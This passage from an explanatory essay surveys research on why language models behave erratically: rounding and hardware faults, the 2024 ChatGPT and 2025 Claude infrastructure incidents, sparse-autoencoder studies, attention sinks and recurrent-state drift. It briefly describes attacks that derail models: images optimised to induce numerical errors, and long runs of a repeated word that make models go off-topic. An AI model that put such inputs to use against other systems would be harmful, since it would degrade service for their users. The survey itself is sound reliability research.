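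The differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one run reported by Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In a run on another configuration, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and involves no random sampling, so they chose different words at this point and continued from them.

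To find out how much this matters, the researchers ran four models under twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations, and the length of its answers to the same problem varied by about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that gives shorter answers, the figures were 1.71 points and about 211 tokens.

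AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, the spread for the same reasoning model was about one point. Rounding is more likely to change long answers because they contain more near-ties where two runs can diverge.

Zhu and colleagues ran models in lower precision on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems and counted how often the final answer differed from that of a reference run in FP32.

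| Format | Answers that differ from the FP32 reference, five models (Zhu and colleagues) | Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, least stable model (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.03 to 16.53% | 9.15 points |
| FP16 | 3.82 to 6.03% | 5.74 points |
| FP32 | 0.00 to 0.01% | 0 |

FP16 has three more significant bits than BF16 and usually gave more consistent results. An exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the other reasoning model in Yuan's tests, which varied more on AIME'24 in FP16 (6.00 points) than in BF16 (4.60).

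Zhu and colleagues also found that nearly all of the error enters when the program rounds results to 16 bits for storage, since most operations calculate in FP32. The error at each layer combines the new rounding error, the error carried up from earlier layers, and the error in the cached keys and values of earlier tokens. In their measurements, the total error grew exponentially with depth. The answers hardly ever changed until the accumulated error passed a certain level, after which changes became much more frequent.

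Calculating everything in FP32 would nearly eliminate the differences, but it made generation 4.2 to 13.1 times slower. The researchers propose a faster method that splits a number into two 16-bit parts, one for the main value and one for the remainder. This method reduced the share of changed answers to between 0.06 and 0.10 percent and roughly doubled the time per token.

The more precise method did not systematically raise or lower accuracy, so rounding must turn some wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse. The immediate problem is for oversight, because an investigator who reruns a hospital's model on identical notes but different hardware may not see the diagnosis the doctor saw.

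### Three sizes of disturbance

Small errors could still matter for the feared accident if a model amplified them until its behaviour broke down. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tested this by adding tiny disturbances to the input vectors of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They measured the size of the change in the model's final internal vector relative to the size of the disturbance:

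D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

Here x is the original input, v and ε are the direction and size of the disturbance, and f(x) is the vector from which the model computes its scores for the next token. A D of 10 means the model has amplified the disturbance tenfold.

They describe three regimes. In the stable regime, rounding removes the disturbance, and the output is identical to the last bit. How small the disturbance must be for this to happen depends on the input. In the chaotic regime, the disturbance is just large enough to survive the first rounding, then grows from layer to layer by an amount that depends very little on its direction. Rounding errors dominate the result. In the signal-dominated regime, the disturbance is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and the model responds more strongly in some directions than in others, as expected from its weights. A disturbance of 0.1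 fell into the signal-dominated regime, and one of 10⁻¹⁰ fell into the chaotic regime.

Islam and colleagues measured very large amplification ratios, but the changes in the final vector were small. They moved the input in very small steps and computed the same kind of ratio for each one. For Llama-3.1-8B the average was in the millions, although the median was zero, because most steps changed nothing and a few caused a sudden jump. Even a jump of 0.0001 gives a ratio of one million when the step is 10⁻¹⁰. The largest total change they recorded in the final vector was about 0.015, and in the other three combinations of model and dataset it was below 0.0004.

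Changes of this size can alter the next token only if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. The researchers created such a near-tie by adjusting the input vectors for the prompt "The capital of France is". They tested a fine grid of points around the adjusted input, none more than 10⁻⁸ away along either axis. The top token differed in about 15 to 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring points, and a map of the top token at each point showed some 800 separate patches.

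"Chaos" here means sensitivity to tiny differences, and either winning token may begin a sensible sentence. The disturbances are also smaller than any a user could type, since a user can only swap one token for another, which changes the input vectors by far more than 10⁻¹⁰. The experiment is therefore a better model of rounding noise from hardware than of a novel input.

Islam and colleagues measured instability on both general-knowledge questions and requests for harmful content. Average instability was higher on the general-knowledge questions for Llama-3.1-8B and higher on the harmful requests for GPT-OSS-20B, although they tested GPT-OSS-20B on only ten prompts of each kind. These results provide no evidence that the numbers become less stable as the topic becomes more unusual, but harmful requests are not strange in the way garbled pasted text is.

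Inputs designed to cause numerical trouble may do so more effectively than chance inputs. In *Induced Numerical Instability*, Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) showed that a person with full access to a model can slightly alter an image to increase numerical errors and worsen the model's answers. In one example, a model described a tiled wall as glass. They tested three models that read images and text, with between about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Part of the effect came from the models' sensitivity to the altered images, which higher precision doesn't fix. The researchers didn't alter the text prompts because they expected the fixed lookup table for text to limit the effect. As with adversarial digits, somebody has to optimise the input on purpose.

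### When the chip gives a wrong result

These errors occur on hardware that works as designed. A defective chip can also return a wrong result without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. A hardware error can be any size, whereas a rounding error is at most half the distance to the next number the format can represent.

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. In BF16, the number 1 is stored as a sign bit of 0, the exponent bits 01111111 and seven zeros. If the last bit flips, the number becomes 1.0078, and the model will probably give the same answer. If the sign bit flips, it becomes −1. If the first exponent bit flips, it becomes infinity, and later calculations may produce NaN. The same flip would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which a check for infinity would miss because it is finite, but which is so large that adding ordinary values to it would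 not change it.

An operator can look for such errors by repeating a calculation on a second chip. However, two fault-free chips of different types may round differently and give slightly different results. The test therefore has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss small errors.

A hardware defect might show up only with particular numbers, but both novel and ordinary inputs could produce those numbers. The fault would usually affect only the requests that pass through one machine, which the operator could remove from service. A software error in a widely used calculation can affect many more users at once.

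### The night ChatGPT wrote gibberish

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonsense. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* describes answers that mixed English, Spanish and invented words, or repeated one phrase until it filled the screen. Some replies began normally and then became incoherent, which is roughly what one would expect from a fault in choosing tokens, since later tokens build on earlier mistakes.

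OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to an optimisation OpenAI had made to its own software, which introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The small programs that carry out the model's calculations returned incorrect results on certain configurations of GPUs.

OpenAI announced an investigation at 23:40 UTC and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. It did not publish when the bug went live, so the delay before detection is unknown. The company rolled out a fix, and its status page shows normal operation about seven and a half hours after the first notice. Gizmodo's times imply about sixteen and a half hours, so the duration is also uncertain.

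OpenAI did not say what share of requests was affected. Users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, were among those who complained, but Digital Trends noted that some people could use the service without any problem. OpenAI also did not explain why its tests had missed the bug. Because the bug depended on certain GPU configurations, the new code may have worked correctly on the machines where engineers tried it.

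### Anthropic's three bugs

The errors that Claude models made in August and September 2025 were less obvious, and Anthropic took much longer to find their causes. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three separate faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Cause | Share of requests | Start and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | The system sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Began 5 August; Anthropic corrected the routing from 4 September |
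| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens | No figure published | Began 25 August; Anthropic undid the change on 2 September |
| Lost tokens | New code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler | No figure published | Began 25 or 26 August; Anthropic undid the change for two models on 4 and 12 September |

The routing error was small until 29 August, when a routine change to how traffic was distributed sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. Some had more messages misrouted than others because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server as the first.

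The second fault produced the oddest output. The model could insert a Thai greeting into its answer to an English question, or write code with obvious syntax errors.

The third arose from a mismatch between number formats. Claude computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, carried out some of the steps in FP32. Two parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the program dropped the most likely token. Anthropic noticed a case of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

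The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the program used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. This closely matches what Avižienis and colleagues call an "elusive" fault. Anthropic switched to an exact method, moved more of the calculation to FP32 and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

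Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared, and the corrected routing did not reach every platform until 18 September.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and their results were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody linked them at first to that day's traffic change. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters and more sensitive evaluations, and has promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service.

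InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who thought this didn't go far enough and criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. His criticism is especially fair for the third bug. A model can recover from a bad token and still score well on a general evaluation, whereas a unit test would directly check the function that finds the most likely token. But the test would have caught the bug only if it used one of the batch sizes at which the function failed.

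The operators' own changes to the software or its configuration caused all of these failures, which occurred while people were asking ordinary questions. Both companies could therefore end the failures by correcting or undoing those changes. If a novel input were the cause, there might be no recent change to undo, and the operator would have to block the input or stop the system. Undoing a change also doesn't remove what an agent wrote in its notes during the fault.

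## Do a model's internal representations break apart under strange inputs?

A representation is the pattern of activations a network uses to encode something about its input. Fragmentation means that the network encodes one thing in several disconnected or conflicting pieces. The outputs of an Uber test car's software showed a similar inconsistency in 2018, when it classified the same pedestrian at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object before the car hit her.

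"Breaking apart" could describe at least three different findings about neural networks. Corrupted inputs activate more of a model's concepts than clean inputs do. Training can leave a network's knowledge in separate, tangled pieces even when its outputs are correct. And one circuit in language models can respond to the middle of a text as if it were the beginning. Only the faulty circuit has a well-documented link to erratic output.

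### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network seems to encode many more concepts than it has numbers in its vectors. Many researchers therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to find these directions. It approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

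x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that concept (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises active concepts, so most of the strengths end up at exactly zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

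Researchers name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If these are all pictures of dogs, they call it a dog concept. Such a "concept" is only an entry in the autoencoder's list, and the network may not use it as a person would.

### Shuffled words and typos

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, cut ordinary texts into pieces, shuffled the pieces and fed them to Pythia-160m, a small language model with twelve layers. For each layer, they had trained an autoencoder with 24,576 possible concepts on normal text, and they counted how many of these concepts were active on average.

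| Text | Layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.3 | 67.6 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled in pieces of 30 words | 12.9 | 71.4 | 10.4 |
| Shuffled in pieces of 6 words | 12.7 | 91.5 | 10.9 |
| Shuffled in pieces of 2 words | 12.7 | 130.4 | 13.5 |
| Shuffled word by word | 13.1 | 149.0 | 14.9 |

The count more than doubled in layer 9 but hardly changed in layer 3, and by the last layer the increase was down to about four concepts. Suresh and colleagues report the same pattern for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, but the effect was much smaller. Shuffling small patches of a picture raised the count by about 4 percent in layer 6, from 966 to 1,004, and by less than 1 percent in every other layer.

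These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that features shrank on strange inputs. Kang's team measured the size of the signal, and a small vector can still need many directions to describe it.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, the same five researchers used typos instead of shuffling. They made one typo in each affected word by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitals. In their 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on text without typos, the number of active concepts rose almost in proportion to the number of typos. When every word had a typo, layer 6 had nearly 30 percent more active concepts than on clean text.

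They also combined the concept count and the approximation error into a single score of how unusual a text was. Clean stories scored 527.9 and stories with typos in half the words scored 568.7. Shakespeare's text scored 600.4, although it is neither corrupted nor disorderly. The score therefore seems to measure how unfamiliar a text is to this model, which was trained only on simple stories.

Typos also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. With typos in only 5 percent of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent correct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1 to 74.9 percent. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a reasoning model, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. The number of active concepts in Llama rose with the number of typos, but the researchers had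 no access to the internals of OpenAI's models.

The drop was smaller on a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models might have seen in training. Llama's score on that version fell from 53.7 to 46.3 percent with typos in three-quarters of the words, so some of the drop on the original test may have come from typos disrupting the recall of memorised questions. These results don't look like a collapse, since GPT-4o mini still answered 68.8 percent of the original questions correctly at the same typo rate, while guessing would have scored about 25 percent.

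### Is the autoencoder outside its own training data?

The autoencoders in these experiments were trained on ordinary data. Corrupted text is therefore out of distribution for the autoencoders as well as for the model, so the extra concepts may come from the autoencoders rather than the model.

Suppose an autoencoder's list contains the direction (1, 0), which responds to lamps, and the direction (0, 1), which responds to invoices. The autoencoder needs only one concept to describe a normal activation such as (3, 0), but it needs both to describe a strange activation such as (2, 2). The model's later layers may respond to (2, 2) in a third way that the autoencoder has no entry for, so needing both concepts doesn't mean that the model has confused a lamp with an invoice.

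*At the Edge of Understanding* deliberately uses this effect, treating a long list of concepts or a poor approximation as a sign of unusual activations. As the number of typos increased, the lists got longer and the approximations got worse. The researchers got nearly identical results with autoencoders that started from different random weights, so the finding doesn't depend on one particular set of starting weights. But all the autoencoders learned from the same clean stories, so they would have the same blind spots. The experiments are good evidence that corrupted text produces unusual activations, but a concept count can't show that the model has inferred things that aren't there.

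For images, Suresh and colleagues have a better answer to the objection. They gave CLIP 1.3 million pictures of random noise and trained autoencoders only on the resulting activations, so noise was the autoencoders' normal input. Then they checked which of 50,000 real photographs activated each concept most. Many concepts had a clear theme. One in layer 11 responded to sharks, and one in layer 12 responded to elephants.

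They also tested whether these directions could affect CLIP's output. They added each direction to the activations for 32 neutral pictures and counted it as effective only if CLIP's label for all 32 changed to the direction's concept. Some directions passed, mostly in the early and middle layers. Noise therefore activates some of the directions that CLIP uses for real objects. But they added the directions at an artificially high strength, so the test doesn't show that noise alone activates them strongly enough to change CLIP's output. They also ran the test only on images, whereas the large increases in concept counts were in text.

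### Do the extra concepts cause the errors?

Researchers can test whether a model's internal concepts affect its output by changing the concepts and seeing whether the output changes. Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B, a small Google model, summarise 1,006 articles. A second model scored each summary from 0 to 1 according to how much of its content was missing from the article, which is one kind of hallucination. The concepts active in a middle layer while Gemma read the article predicted about 27 percent of the variation in these scores.

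The researchers then set the ten most predictive concepts, out of 16,384, to zero. Among the 252 summaries with the worst scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This suggests that the concepts contributed to the invented content, though it is unclear how much. Summaries picked for their extreme scores would probably improve somewhat after almost any change to the calculation, so the fair comparison is with setting ten randomly chosen concepts to zero. The intervention also replaced the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them. The articles were not corrupted, so the result is only weak evidence about strange inputs.

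In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights to move the concept strengths for these transcripts towards the average for clean passages. The share of exact answers rose from 49.5 to 58.3 percent, close to the original model's 60.0 percent on clean text. But the same weights raised the score on clean text to 67.9 percent. The gap between clean and error-filled passages only narrowed from 10.5 to 9.6 points, so most of the gain came from an improvement that applied to both.

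The errors in all of these experiments were also orderly. The models chose the wrong letter or wrote a fluent summary with an invented detail. An unusual number of active concepts may still be a useful warning sign, but nobody has shown that it makes a model's output erratic.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also have disorganised knowledge before it receives any strange input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

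Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting any neuron's activation in the same way lets a viewer see how the network builds the skull step by step, which is impossible with a language model.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from fifteen at a time. The software then produced mutated versions of the networks behind the chosen pictures. The skull emerged from a long series of these choices without anybody planning it. Kumar and colleagues then took a network of the same shape and gave it random weights. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, to train it to copy the skull, and the resulting picture looked identical to the original.

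The two networks were very different internally. The bred network had left-right symmetry from an early layer onward, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network built the two halves from an irregular patchwork that became symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or close one eye, whereas every such change in the trained network produced a meaningless distortion.

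Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, the symmetry of the face, in separate pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

Kumar and colleagues still found the disorder when they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones, when they used ordinary ReLU networks, and when they tried two other pictures. Gradient descent may not be the main cause, since bloated networks also appeared in an earlier experiment where Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm aimed directly at a fixed picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that working towards a single fixed goal matters more.

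The experiment shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different internals, but it doesn't test whether the disorganised network performs worse on unfamiliar inputs. It changed weights rather than inputs, and a deployed model's weights stay fixed. The skull network also trained on every pixel of its picture, so the comparison includes no unfamiliar inputs.

### Why split knowledge might fail only on unfamiliar inputs

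Fragmented knowledge could cause failures on novel inputs. Where a network has many training examples, it can learn the right answers for each kind of case separately, and nobody notices that its knowledge is fragmented. Where examples are rare, it has to extend what it learned elsewhere, which may fail if it learned a collection of narrow rules instead of one general rule.

The furniture shop's agent, for instance, might have learned one procedure for counting the days since a lamp was delivered and a separate one for sofas. With thousands of examples of each, it would get both right. If the shop started selling garden ponds, the agent might apply neither procedure, or apply both and get different answers. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this duplication would be a dormant fault in the weights.

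There is little evidence about large models. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 all three times. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list, but failed all three times when asked to replace every second word in a sentence. It could draw a man with an extra thumb on one hand, but not an ape with one.

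These examples are suggestive, but each rests on a few trials, and some have other explanations. For example, replacing words in a sentence conflicts with grammar in a way that replacing numbers does not. Studies of models' internal workings provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a model that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules about particular squares rather than the general rules of the game. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic with a similar collection of partial rules.

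The hypothesis is also hard to refute by looking only at a model's outputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that a newer model may stop making an error because it has unified its knowledge, or simply because it has seen enough examples to cover the gap. The skull example supports this point, but the same point means that success on familiar tasks can't count against the hypothesis. A better test would compare models with more and less fractured knowledge on problems that neither had seen. Even if the hypothesis is right, it most directly predicts inconsistency, such as a model getting sums right when they involve pencils but wrong when they involve geese.

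### Attention sinks

Fragmentation in the last sense involves a useful circuit. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so the model has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Language models learn to put much of it on the first token, whose value adds little to the result. Researchers call a token that absorbs attention this way an attention sink, and earlier work found that sinks are important for fluent text.

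Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 creates its sink. Each layer has many attention heads, which run in parallel with their own queries and keys. In the first layer, heads tend to score a token's own key lower than the keys of other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it must put all its weight on itself. Its output therefore differs from those of later tokens, and this difference marks it.

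In the next layer, two "sink neurons" respond to the mark and add very large values to the first token's vector. Later layers then give this token a large share of their attention.

### How a repeated word passes for the start of a text

Models that have to repeat one word many times sometimes start writing about something else. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a run of the word "poem" led LLaMA-1 to write about industrialisation in the nineteenth-century United States and then get stuck repeating the same few sentences about growth and social change. Other researchers had described this fault in 2023.

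They trace the problem to the first layer's way of recognising the first token. Suppose a text has k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one word. In a simplified attention head, each ordinary token has a score of p and each copy a score of r. The ordinary tokens then receive this share of the attention:

share = k·exp(p) / (k·exp(p) + n·exp(r))

If five ordinary tokens each score 3 points higher than a copy, together they get 91 percent of the attention when there are 10 copies, 50 percent when there are 100, 9 percent when there are 1,000, and about 2 percent when there are 4,000. Their share falls because there are more copies, even though each ordinary token still scores higher than each copy.

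The remaining attention goes to the copies. These models add position information only to queries and keys, so the copies all have the same value in the first layer, and their average is that same value. The output for the last copy therefore approaches what the layer would produce if that word were the entire text, which is the output the layer uses to detect a first token.

Yona and colleagues prove that the first layer's output for a repeated word becomes indistinguishable from its output for the word alone as the number of copies goes to infinity. In LLaMA-2, 500 copies of a word such as "cat" after a short introduction were enough to bring the two outputs close. The layer then marks the copies as first tokens, the sink neurons add large values to their vectors, and later layers direct their attention to the copies as if each one began the text.

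The same kind of failure occurred in four models, although the number of copies needed to cause it varied widely. The last column shows how the researchers' proposed repair affected results on five standard tests.

| Model | Copies needed | Sink neurons found | Change in test scores after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 | −1.83 to +0.26 points |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | −0.18 to +0.97 points |
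| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | No figure published |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | −1.11 to −0.48 points |

False sinks fit the definition of destabilisation better than an increased concept count does. Vectors in the middle of a text reach a size that normally occurs only at the start. The model keeps the keys and values of the copies in its cache, so the false sinks should persist until the conversation ends or somebody clears them. The numbers all stay finite, so a check for NaN would find nothing.

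Nobody needs special access or a carefully optimised input to cause it. A garbled spreadsheet could cause it by accident if a column of empty cells turned into thousands of copies of one symbol with nothing between them. But in LLaMA-2, repeating some words, such as "dust" or "another", didn't create a sink. The way LLaMA-2's first layer marks the first token was specific to that model, and all four models are small and at least two years old, so current large models may behave differently.

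### Switching neurons off

To test whether the sink neurons were responsible, Yona and colleagues ablated them, setting their output to zero, and gave LLaMA-2 several words, each repeated 1,200 times. The vectors of both the first token and the copies became much smaller, which confirms that the same neurons enlarge both. The researchers measured the vectors in this test, not the text the model wrote.

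The repair leaves the first token alone, since the model needs its normal sink. It records how active a sink neuron is at the second token, where no sink belongs, and uses that value for every later token. In the published examples, LLaMA-1 then kept repeating the word as instructed. These are only a few examples, but they directly connect the neuron's activity to the output. The repair did little harm to performance, although Mistral scored slightly lower on all five tests. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the repair doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, because a transformer of this type will always have trouble distinguishing a very long run of one token from a single one.

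Other neurons may be even more important. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling a handful of neurons was enough to destroy a large model's language ability. The researchers disabled each neuron by replacing its output with zero, which is an ordinary number, so a model can stop producing usable language without any overflow or NaN. Because they disabled the neurons directly, the experiment doesn't show whether any input could have the same effect.

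### Which findings explain erratic output?

Of these findings, only the repeated-word failure has evidence for nearly every step from the input to erratic text, including a repair that stops the failure. Fractured knowledge could plausibly cause inconsistent answers, but nobody has yet compared fractured and well-organised models on unfamiliar inputs. A rise in active concepts accompanies errors, and a few concepts may help to cause some of them, but the rise is at most correlated with erratic output.

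How strange an input looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Typos make text look chaotic, but they mostly caused a moderate increase in wrong answers. One word repeated a thousand times looks orderly, yet it made several models produce output completely unrelated to the prompt. Engineers can better estimate the chance that a novel input will destabilise a system by considering which circuits it might trigger than by measuring how far it is from the training data.

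## How does a small disturbance grow over a long run?

A language model reads its own output, and an agent also reads the results of its actions, so a slip at step 10 can become a serious failure at step 500. This feedback also gives the agent a chance to correct the slip, because the evidence, such as an error message from a badly written command, is usually still in its context at step 11.

In the simplest case, each step multiplies a disturbance by a fixed factor g:

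disturbance after t steps = initial disturbance × gᵗ

Suppose each step multiplies a disturbance by a factor g. If g is 1.01, a disturbance of 0.001 grows past 1 in about 700 steps, and if g is 0.99, it shrinks to a thousandth of its size in about the same time. Over a long run, whether g is above or below 1 matters far more than the disturbance's initial size.

Text changes less smoothly than activations do, because a slight change in the activations usually alters the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Most of these changes are harmless, such as "big" instead of "large". A few lead the agent into error, for example when it records that an order has arrived while the van is still on the road. How often an agent makes such errors and how often it recovers are therefore a better guide to how a long run will go than the size of any one disturbance.

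### An invented model with two states

Suppose an agent is always either coherent or derailed. At each step, a coherent agent derails with probability p and a derailed agent recovers with probability r. If c is the probability that the agent is coherent now, the probability at the next step is

c(next) = (1 − p)·c + r·(1 − c)

Without recovery, the probability of still being coherent after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ. With a 0.2 percent chance of derailing per step, that is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5 percent, after 1,000 steps. With recovery, c settles at the level where derailments and recoveries balance:

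p·c = r·(1 − c), so c = r / (p + r)

If the chance of recovery is 2 percent per step, this gives 0.02 / 0.022, or about 91 percent.

| Chance of derailing per step | Chance of recovering per step | Coherent at step 100 | Coherent at step 1,000 | Coherent at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 81.9% | 13.5% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
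| 0.1% | 2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Doubling the chance of recovery (r) has the same long-run effect as halving the chance of derailing (p), because the effect depends only on the ratio of p to r. Without recovery, every run eventually derails, even if the error rate is very low.

A lot can go wrong along the way even when c is high. With recovery, 86.5 percent of runs still derail at least once in the first 1,000 steps, and a derailment lasts 1/r, or 50 steps, on average. If the furniture shop's agent can issue one refund per step, it could issue 50 wrong refunds during a derailment of average length.

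The model also assumes that p and r stay fixed. A strange input could raise p, and r may fall the longer an agent stays derailed, because its context fills with its own confused text. Reliability engineers call it a metastable failure when a system stays broken after the original trigger has gone. How close real systems come to this kind of failure depends on the kind of state they carry forward.

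### Recurrent models on texts longer than their training texts

Some language models feed back more than text. A recurrent model such as Mamba compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, which it updates with each token:

hₜ = Aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ·xₜ

Here h is the state and x is the new input. A determines how much of the old state the model keeps, and B determines how strongly the model writes the new input into the state. The model's output depends on earlier tokens only through h.

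In Mamba-2, A works as a retention factor between 0 and 1, so each layer's update shrinks whatever is already in the state, including a disturbance. The state can still grow, because new tokens may add to it faster than old ones fade. If each token adds 1 and retention is 0.99, the state levels off near 100 within about 500 tokens. If retention is 0.9999, the state is about 1,850 after 2,048 tokens and about 5,590 after 8,192, and it is still rising towards 10,000. A model trained only on texts of 2,048 tokens would never have reached a state of 5,590 in training.

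Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, found retention of this kind in real models. In one layer of Mamba-2, three of the eight heads they plotted kept more than 99.7 percent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. They also hid a five-digit number in long texts and asked the models to recall it. All but the smallest model recalled it almost perfectly in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but did badly or failed completely beyond 16,000. The models failed even when the number was near the end of the text, so it couldn't simply have faded, and older material was interfering with newer material.

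Chen and colleagues attribute errors on long texts to a state that is too large for the training texts. A model that can store everything it reads never has to learn to discard anything. As evidence, a model they trained on texts of 512 tokens could handle longer texts early in training but gradually lost the ability. When they manually weakened the model's retention and its writing of new entries, without further training, it made fewer errors on long texts but performed somewhat worse on short ones. They also found that the variance of some heads' states rose sharply past the training length, mostly because of a few extreme values. The input in that test consisted only of line breaks, which are as orderly as the repeated words that create false attention sinks.

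In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose that a model fails when a long text takes its state into a region that training never explored. They have evidence that the size of the state is not the cause, despite the extreme values described above. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters and training texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. After a little extra training, the model coped with longer texts even though its state was now larger at almost every position. The state's distribution now stayed roughly the same past the training length.

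The researchers tested this by changing the model's starting state. A recurrent model normally starts each training text from a state of zeros. The researchers trained three Mamba-2 models for 100 extra steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training, with four other kinds of starting state.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better on long texts | Still fails | Still fails |
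| Noise with the mean and spread of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state from an unrelated text | Handles 32,000 tokens | Handles 32,000 tokens | Handles 32,000 tokens |
| Final state from the preceding part of the same text | Handles 32,000 tokens | Handles 32,000 tokens | Handles 32,000 tokens |

The models did better when their starting states more closely resembled the ones that long texts produce. Starting from an unrelated text's final state, a method called State Passing, worked as well as training on consecutive parts of long texts. With 500 training steps, it extended the usable length from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000. It also helped on tasks that require combining facts from distant parts of a text, so the models were still using some of the earlier text.

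This is a clear case of destabilisation that doesn't depend on novel content. Forty pages of spreadsheet would take such a model far past 2,048 tokens whether or not the text was garbled. But the experiments used small models and measured prediction errors and recall, not how erratic the models' own writing became. A plain transformer has no fixed-size summary that could drift like this. The remedy takes few resources and suggests a general precaution, which is to train a system from the internal states it will reach late in a run as well as from a fresh start.

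### Chatbots that drift out of character

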